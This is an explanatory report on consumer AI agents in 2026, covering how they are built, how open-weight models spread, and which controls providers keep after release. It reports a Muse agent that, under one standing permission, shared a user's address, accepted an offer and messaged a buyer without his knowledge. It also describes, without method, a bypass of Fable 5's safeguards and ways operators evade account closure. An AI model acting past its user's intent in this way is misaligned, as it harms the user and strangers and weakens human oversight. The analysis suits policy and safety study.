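# Capable AI agents in the hands of the public: the risks, and what can be controlled after release

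## What a consumer AI agent is and who now has one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. An agent asked to sell a bicycle or cancel a subscription will open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and spend money until it finishes or gets stuck, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. During 2026 such agents reached the general public, some as services that large companies run and others as free programs that anyone can copy and alter.

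Where each part of an agent runs determines who can still correct it, limit it or switch it off once people have their own copies of the agent or of the model inside it.

### The parts of an agent

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the best-known free agent, lists planning, memory and tool use as the abilities that turn a language model into an agent. Dividing an agent into model, harness, tools, permissions and memory is more useful for working out who controls what.

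The model is the trained network, which takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the model's input, reads the output, performs whatever action the output specifies and feeds the result back in. A product can change its model and keep its harness. OpenAI launched its consumer agents, called dots, on its top model, GPT-6 Astra, and began routing tasks to cheaper models a few weeks later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

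Tools are what the harness lets the model use, such as a web browser, a folder of files, a mailbox or a payment card. Dots could link to more than 4,000 apps at launch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). By December, more than 10,000 plugins were available, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Meta's agent, Muse, can also set up its own connection to any service with a public API (a documented interface for other programs), as Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* explains. Users of some agents also add skills, which are packages of instructions, and often code, for particular tasks.

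Permissions determine which tools the agent can use and when it must stop for human approval. The user first chooses what a connection allows, such as only reading mail or also sending it. The harness then determines which individual actions need approval. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse pauses before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but completes tasks that Meta considers low-risk without approval.

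The model works only with the text it is given, so the harness provides memory by keeping longer records on disk and adding relevant pieces back when they seem useful. OpenClaw, the free agent that Jin and colleagues examined, stores transcripts of past sessions, and dots draw on a person's earlier ChatGPT conversations. Text from one task, including text written by a stranger, can therefore affect the next.

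These parts work in a loop. The model produces some reasoning and names an action, the harness performs the action, the result goes back into the model as new text, and the cycle repeats. Agents use the same models as chatbots and differ mainly in the loop and in what their tools can access.

### One errand, step by step

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. An Associated Press story carried by KSL describes what happened, and Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* adds details about the settings. Neither explains how Muse works internally, but agents of this kind work in much the same way, so the task probably went roughly as follows.

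1. Robb created the listing and gave Muse the job. The harness bundled his instruction with stored facts about him and a list of the available tools, and sent the bundle to the model.
2. The first turns of the loop produced a template for replies to interested buyers, with Robb's pickup address in it. The harness saved the template.
3. Muse needed access to his Marketplace profile, so a permission prompt appeared. Robb chose "allow always" over "allow one time". He assumed that the agent would still check with him before it gave out the address or accepted an offer.
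4. A buyer wrote. The incoming message restarted the loop, the harness added it to the text for the model, and the model's output named the obvious action, which was to send the template. A standing permission covered that action, so the harness carried it out.
5. The buyer made an offer and asked about pickup. Further turns of the same loop accepted the offer and confirmed the arrangement.
6. The buyer arrived outside the house late at night and sent a message. Another turn answered from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it.

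Robb made one decision, at the permission prompt, and it allowed every later action. Muse also has a separate program, Sentinel, that must approve all internet traffic and can ask the user for permission. Presumably the standing permission satisfied Sentinel too. The two men made amends, and Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. The buyer had not installed an agent, and people in that position are easy to forget when counting those affected by these products.

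### Three arrangements

The same parts can sit on different machines, under different people's control. Most of what can go wrong with an agent, and most of what anyone can do about it, depends on which of these arrangements is in use:

- A company's hosted product. The company runs both model and harness on its own servers, and the user reaches them through an app. Muse and dots work this way. Each Muse user gets a virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in a data centre) with its own browser, and a process that the model cannot read holds the real passwords, as AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes.
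- A copied harness that calls a hosted model. The user installs a program such as OpenClaw on a machine of their own. Files, memory and permissions stay there, but every turn of the loop sends text to a model on a provider's servers, through an account that the provider can close.
- A copied harness that runs an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The user puts model and harness on their own or a rented machine and needs no account with the model's developer.

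In each case the operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent running, can stop it. Whether anyone else can stop it varies. A model provider can restrict how its model is used. Anthropic, for example, barred people from running OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, as Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* mentions in passing. That ban would not have affected someone using a downloaded model.

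A product's name does not show which arrangement a user has. OpenClaw works with both hosted and downloaded models. Chinese developers adapted it to the DeepSeek models, which users can download or reach through DeepSeek's servers. Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw, and Xiaomi and LG have built products on it, so the same open code can also be part of a product or service that a company runs.

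Many people who host their own agent probably still use a provider's models because of cost. The OpenClaw software is free, but providers charge for the text their models process, and an agent that loops all day makes them process a lot. A local model avoids that bill but needs a capable computer, and Xataka notes that rising prices have made this route difficult for ordinary users.

### How agents reached the public

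The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. It appealed to people because they could talk to an agent on their own computer through WhatsApp or Telegram, apps they already knew. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. In March people in Shenzhen queued to have it installed, and the Chinese government moved to restrict its use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks.

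On 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code under another person's account, so neither figure is a count of running agents, and many people who starred the project will never have run it. The nearest thing to a count of working installations is the 42,000 that, according to Xataka, were at one point exposed on the internet because of poor security. The true total must have been higher by an unknown amount, since a properly configured copy would not show up.

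For most of that time, the difficulty of installing OpenClaw kept casual users out. Setup required the command line, and one of the project's maintainers warned that OpenClaw was too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line to use. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation faster and added a new interface. Nine days later, Meta launched Muse and advertised it as needing no technical experience.

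Muse grew faster than any self-hosted program could. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, put its US downloads at 10.2 million within 40 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million in its first 40 days. Marketing explains part of the gap. Meta could promote Muse inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October went to Muse.

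Downloads overstate use. Infobae reported Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million daily active users on 16 October, up 15% in a week. Of the Americans who tried the app, 30% were still using it after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok combined. Meta's own figures fit the estimate of daily users fairly well. *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (Global News, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, he also said that about a quarter of users engaged with Muse daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. The match may be partly luck, because people can also use Muse on the web and inside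 WhatsApp, where an estimate of app use would miss them.

Shopping was the commonest use, so a good share of these agents were spending real money within weeks of launch.

Less data is available for November. Meta opened Muse to adults in the United Kingdom on 24 November, free for most everyday tasks, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026). HeadTopics' *Apptopiaデータ分析* cites the analytics firm Apptopia as finding that 27% of American Claude users and 16% of American ChatGPT users had opened Muse in the previous 30 days. The article wrongly attributes Muse to Anthropic, so these figures may also be wrong. It also mentions signs that people who installed Muse in October were dropping it faster than those who installed it in September.

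OpenAI's initial release was narrower. *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September, describes dots as "always-on agents". OpenAI at first offered them to individuals only on the $100-a-month Pro plan, because they needed a great deal of computing power. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 Plus plan and to Europe. The change in between was mostly in cost. On OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much to run as GPT-6 Astra. iAfrica reported at the time that ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. The subscriber figure is a rough upper limit on how many people could have a dot, but it is a very poor guide to how many do.

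All this suggests that a few million people in North America used a consumer agent on any given day in October 2026, nearly all through a company's hosted product. The number has probably risen since.

### What an organisation has that an individual lacks

Large companies usually run agents under safeguards that are older than AI. Security staff decide which programs can run on company machines. Logs record what each account did, so someone can review them after an incident. The agent gets its own account with narrow rights instead of access to an employee's whole mailbox. A contract with the supplier sets out who pays for which failures, and insurance may cover some of the rest. If a shop had sold Robb's keyboard, the pickup address would have been a shop counter with opening hours.

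An individual who uses an agent must also administer it and handle its security, and often has a single mailbox for everything. Engadget points out that this mailbox may hold a copy of an ID, a tax document or a medical record that its owner once emailed to somebody, and that an agent with access to the account can see all of it. The writer connected Muse to only two outside services, a restaurant-booking site and Spotify, which is sensible but gives up much of what the companies advertise.

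Hosted products give individuals some of this protection. Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and its payment partner covers lost or damaged goods and returns on eligible purchases. This coverage doesn't extend to harms outside shopping, such as a stranger coming to the user's door. People who install OpenClaw get only the protection they set up themselves. Even in version 2.0, the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the machine, is off until the user turns it on.

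Many organisations lack these things too. Freelancers and small businesses use OpenClaw to look for customers, and a three-person firm, like a household, has no security department. Global News reported that some larger enterprises have restricted Muse's access over security concerns, which requires someone whose job is to notice such risks. At others, nobody may have checked for them. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, so a company has agents unless its administrator turns them off.

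## How a capability passes from a few laboratories to the public

A new capability usually appears first in a model that a single company keeps on its own servers. If the delay stays about as long as it has been recently, within about a year many people can rent a comparable model for far less money, and anyone with enough hardware can download one. This happens in five ways: hosted models get cheaper, developers publish weights, small models catch up with older large ones, developers train on the outputs of stronger models, and users copy harnesses and skills.

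One model can reach the public by several routes at once. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. People can download it, buy access from several companies that host it, or use it inside other companies' harnesses.

### Cheaper hosted access

Access to a capability gets cheaper when a provider lowers its price or offers a cheaper model that does the same work. The model stays on the provider's servers, so nobody else receives a copy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combines price records from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In these records, the price of reaching a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost $1 to $2 next year.

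According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which could be as little as threefold a year. The price per answer may have fallen less, because a newer model may use more tokens for each answer.

Much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, as *The Price of Progress* points out, so new capabilities tend to be expensive at first and then get cheap. OpenAI's dots, for example, moved from the Pro plan to the much cheaper Plus plan in about two months. People who get a capability this way still need an account, which the provider can close.

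### Publication of weights

When a developer publishes weights, people copy the model itself. Copying costs very little and running can cost a great deal, as Kimi K3 shows. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it to work with weights of only 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the memory needed for the weights is:

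2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights would fill 44 cards. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and would fill 49. It is larger partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Some parts of the network probably also keep more than 4 bits per weight. The text that the model is working on needs further memory.

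Downloading the file over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours. Epoch AI gives an August 2025 price of just under $2,500 per card, so forty-nine cards would cost about $120,000, not including the machines needed to hold and connect them.

K3's design reduces the computation needed but not the memory. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with 896 specialised parts, or experts, of which only 16 help to produce each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be quickly accessible. An owner could keep them on a disk and read in the active ones for each token, but that would mean moving up to 52 gigabytes per token, which takes about seven seconds on a fast home drive. At that rate, a 5,000-token task would take about ten hours.

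People who run K3 at a useful speed use data-centre chips. The cloud company Hyperstack needed 32 Nvidia H100 cards of 80 gigabytes each. Twenty would have held the weights, but the software has to divide the network evenly, and 32 was the only number that worked. They cost $64 an hour at the spot price, a discount rate for spare capacity. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user managed with 16 larger cards. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists set-ups with 32 of those larger cards or 16 of a newer type. Hyperstack says Moonshot recommends 64 or more cards for efficiency.

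At $64 an hour, running a private copy costs about $1,500 a day. When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At that price, $64 buys more than four million written tokens, far more than one person's agent is likely to produce in an hour. Most people who use the largest open-weight models therefore have to rent whole machines or share them through a provider, and the company that owns the machines can refuse them service.

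Moonshot's licence restricts these providers slightly. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Private users don't need one. The spread of capable models is limited much more by developers' decisions about whether to publish the weights, and the developers of the most capable models have so far kept theirs private.

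### Smaller models that match older large ones

People don't need to rent a machine to run a model that fits on one graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models a single 32-gigabyte gaming card could run matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Google's Gemma 2, released in June 2024, is a good example. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It was also slightly ahead on LMArena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. If that figure is right, Gemma was more than sixty times smaller. At 4 bits each, its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes.

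By this route, developers learn about data and training methods from each other's papers or work them out again for themselves. Training the new model still costs money, but less each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* offers a high estimate of a sixtyfold yearly fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level. According to the discussion there, a model that is cheap to train may still be expensive to run, because recent models can also do a lot of computing each time they respond.

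Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. The measurement is also more than a year old and is weak evidence about agents. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single 32-gigabyte graphics card would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was some months behind the best closed models. If Osman is right, this kind of capability will take closer to two years to get from the best closed models to a home computer.

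### Distillation

A developer can also learn from somebody else's model through distillation. The developer sends a strong model (the teacher) a very large number of tasks, collects the answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student picks up whatever behaviour the answers reveal, even if the teacher is hosted and its weights never leave the provider's servers. For agents, the answers can include long sequences of tool calls that show how to complete a task.

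Collecting the material is cheap by industry standards. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $75,000 at $15 per million tokens. Training on such material can improve a model substantially. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch's table. Alibaba's own Qwen model of the same size, which was four months older, scored 47%.

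DeepSeek owned that teacher model and published the result. Disputes arise when a developer distils another company's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That would be an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may explain why such collection is hard to spot. The accusation comes from a competitor, and outsiders can't check the account records behind it. Even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't show how much of any later model's ability came from Claude.

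Providers slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's full reasoning. A student model also learns little about subjects on which the teacher model refuses to answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible because American providers filter many answers about attacking software, so a copier would collect few of them, but it assumes that Moonshot relied on such answers.

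### Copied harnesses and skills

Harnesses and skills are the easiest parts of an agent to copy because they are ordinary code and text. Anyone can copy OpenClaw for free, and the main obstacle to its spread was that it was hard to install.

Models and harnesses are also largely interchangeable. Moonshot's service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a harness for either company's models should need little change to work with K3. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 scored 73.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and 72.9 in Moonshot's own harness. Moonshot chose and ran the test, but the small difference suggests that K3's coding ability doesn't depend on one company's harness.

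A better harness or a new skill can also make an old model more useful without a new release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open-weight models without tuning its set-up to them, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly as a result. A test at release may therefore underestimate what users can later do with the same weights.

### How long the delay is

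The release lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months. They come from AISI, Epoch AI (whose newer results are in *Open-weight models*), yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark.

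| Test | Period or model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 | AISI |
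| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 | AISI |
| Cyber benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day, and four months is the average lag over the period.

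The size of the lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It is therefore behind Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter rule, but can count as level under the looser one because the margins of error overlap.

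AISI compared models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from these results. It also declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

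It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025, and its newer figure is shorter. But Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. Epoch's October estimate of the lag on cyber tasks is longer than AISI's estimate for short tasks, but they used different tests and models.

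Open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it came out, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's estimate of a four-month lag is compatible with that judgment, because closed models had improved a great deal in the meantime. These estimates all measure how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open-weight models have now. Open-weight models may take more or less time to match today's best closed models, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

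For some users, the lag matters less than whether a model is good enough for the job. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, partly because using it forced him to follow the code closely.

### Why equal scores can hide a weaker agent

Benchmark scores probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, especially on long tasks that an agent does alone. Developers can train on a public test's questions, by accident or on purpose, or adjust a model until it does well on them. *How far behind are open models* measured how long after a closed model first passed each score an open-weight model did the same, using 17 benchmarks. The lag was nearly twice as long on the eight private benchmarks as on the public ones.

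Some of that difference may come from how the models were compared. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep private test questions secret, and the hosts' copies sometimes work slightly worse than the original. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also made most of the judgements about which comparisons to include, although the paper's human authors overruled some of them. The paper speculates that the gap in real work is larger still, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

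Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%. They would score one point apart on a test of single questions, but on a 100-step task where every step has to succeed, the first would finish 37% of the time and the second 13%. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but models with similar scores on a short test can still differ in whether they complete a long task.

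AISI's simulated attacks fit this pattern. One of them has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about where the older Opus 4.5 did. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it failed to keep track of a long plan.

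Moonshot's own table shows a similar pattern outside cyber. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, K3 scored 84.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0. On OSWorld 2.0, where every model does worse, K3 scored 58.3 and Fable 5 scored 66.1. The pattern doesn't hold on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, where K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35, though Moonshot notes that fallbacks on 35% of the tasks may have lowered Fable 5's score.

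In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) view open-weight models more favourably. They argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, and that this was not true of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. They could be right even if these models trail on the hardest work, because most paid work is less demanding.

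Low prices can make up for some unreliability. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro and keep the best. This works when the user can easily recognise a success and failed attempts do no damage, as with a program that can be checked by running tests. It is unsuitable for sending emails or making purchases, because failed attempts also have real effects.

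## What control is lost when a model or an agent is copied

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict, correct or withdraw it after release. It can do none of those things to a copy that someone has downloaded, because the copy works without the company. People who copy only an agent's harness may still depend on a model developer, because their agent needs a model from somewhere.

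### What the provider of a hosted model can do

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists six controls that a developer has over a model it hosts, counting two overlapping items as one. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and used most of these controls on it within a few weeks, which makes it a convenient example. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, mainly ones that defend computer systems.

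The provider of a hosted model can:

- Watch use, because every request passes through its servers. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and distillation. At launch, when a classifier was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.
- Limit rates, which slows down anyone who needs thousands of answers or attempts.
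- Close accounts. This works less well on people who can easily open new ones, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blamed on Chinese developers suggest.
- Update safeguards. A change on the provider's servers applies to every user at once.
- Investigate abuse. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that someone has spread over many requests.
- Withdraw the model. Providers do this routinely with old models. Google Cloud, which also sells access to Fable 5, lists its retirement date as no sooner than 8 June 2027, a day short of a year after launch.

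Some of this control reduces customers' privacy. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, paying users of earlier Claude models could opt out of having their data kept, which regulated industries require, but users of Fable 5 can't.

Customers also can't always tell what a provider has changed. Fable 5 launched with a limit that made it less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company backed down a day after launch. A provider can't add such a limit to a model that is already on someone's own disk.

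### Which controls survive in each arrangement

The table shows what the company behind the model can still do. In the last column, that company is the developer that published the weights.

| Control | Company's hosted product | Copied harness, hosted model | Copied harness, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Yes, text and actions | Only what reaches the model | No |
| Limit rates | Yes | Yes, for its own model | No |
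| Close accounts | Yes, and the agent stops | Yes, but the operator can change model | No account to close |
| Update safeguards | Yes, in model and harness | Yes, in the model only | Only in new versions |
| Investigate abuse | Yes, from full records | From the model's side of the record | No records of its own |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, but the operator can change model | No |

The first column is simple when one company runs everything, as Meta does with Muse, because the company can see both the model's tool calls and what the harness then did.

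A model's provider sees less of what an agent does when the agent runs on a copied harness. The provider can see in the text of a turn that the model asked to send an email, but not whether the harness sent it, unless a later turn includes the result. If an operator splits a task among several providers, each has only part of the record, which makes abuse harder to investigate.

Closing an account stops this kind of agent only until its operator finds another model. Everything except the model is already on the operator's machine, so switching may take little more than a new account and a change in the settings. The replacement may be weaker, so losing access is a serious obstacle for an operator whose task needs the best closed model, but only a nuisance for one who wants to send thousands of simple messages.

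A model provider can make its model refuse a request, but it can't make someone else's harness turn on a sandbox or ask for approval before a purchase. Muse's internet gatekeeper and separate password store are dependable partly because Meta runs them where users can't edit them. OpenClaw's maintainers can publish a safer version, but each user decides whether to install it and can delete any part of it. Removing a malicious skill from a download site also doesn't delete existing copies.

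Some open-weight models belong in the middle column, because many people rent access to them instead of running their own copy. A company that hosts Kimi K3 has all six controls over its own service. These controls are weaker than Anthropic's over Fable 5, because a customer who loses access to Kimi K3 at one host can get it from another, while every reseller of Fable 5 depends on Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

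On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The directive applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

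The shutdown also affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic directly. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Anthropic told developers that sessions already running on Fable 5 would end in an error, new sessions would use another Claude model, and requests from outside programs would fail. An OpenClaw user whose agent ran on Fable 5 would therefore have had a working harness but no model until they chose another.

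Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The public had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

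The harm to users is harder to establish, because Anthropic's posts give no estimate of lost work or money. Subscribers were supposed to have Fable 5 at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but the shutdown took away the last ten days. When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After complaints, Anthropic extended existing subscribers' access to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). They got back slightly more days than they had lost, though their use was capped for at least the first week. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could also claim a partial refund.

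The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In the following two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Since the model's return, the classifier has also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

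Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban on Fable 5 because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report that Engadget cites. A developer couldn't keep such a promise for copies on other people's machines.

Withdrawing a model does most good when no other available model can do the same work, so it isn't clear how much danger this withdrawal removed. Anthropic says it later gave the same task to other models, and every one it tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor. But if its tests are right, anyone could have got that particular help from another model throughout those 19 days.

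The government could also restrict a model before it spread. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a limit works for a hosted model at any time, but for an open-weight model only before its weights are published.

### Why nobody can recall Kimi K3

Moonshot published K3's weights in July. If it later discovered that K3 was far more dangerous than it had thought, it could stop selling access, delete the files from its own page and ask other hosts to do the same. That would make the model harder for new users to find, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

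Moonshot can't turn off a downloaded copy of its model, because the copy can run without contacting Moonshot. The weights are a long list of numbers, and the program that runs them only has to do arithmetic with them. A developer could ship its model with a program that checks for permission before it starts, but the owner of the copy could run the same weights in a different program.

A partial recall achieves little, because one surviving copy is enough to make more. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it on request, ten copies would remain, and any of those ten people could put it online again. Those most likely to refuse probably include the people the recall was meant to stop. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise says that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

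For now, K3's size gives Moonshot and the hosting companies some influence they wouldn't have over a smaller model. Few individuals own the hardware to run K3 at a useful speed, so if every host dropped it, most people would be unable to use it. This protection weakens with time, since people can keep a copy of K3 until suitable hardware is cheap.

Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, unlike launching a hosted model. A developer can publish private weights later, but it can't make published weights private again, so mistakes in testing matter more. The Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing, but Anthropic could still change the model's filters. If outsiders find a comparable problem in a downloaded model, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

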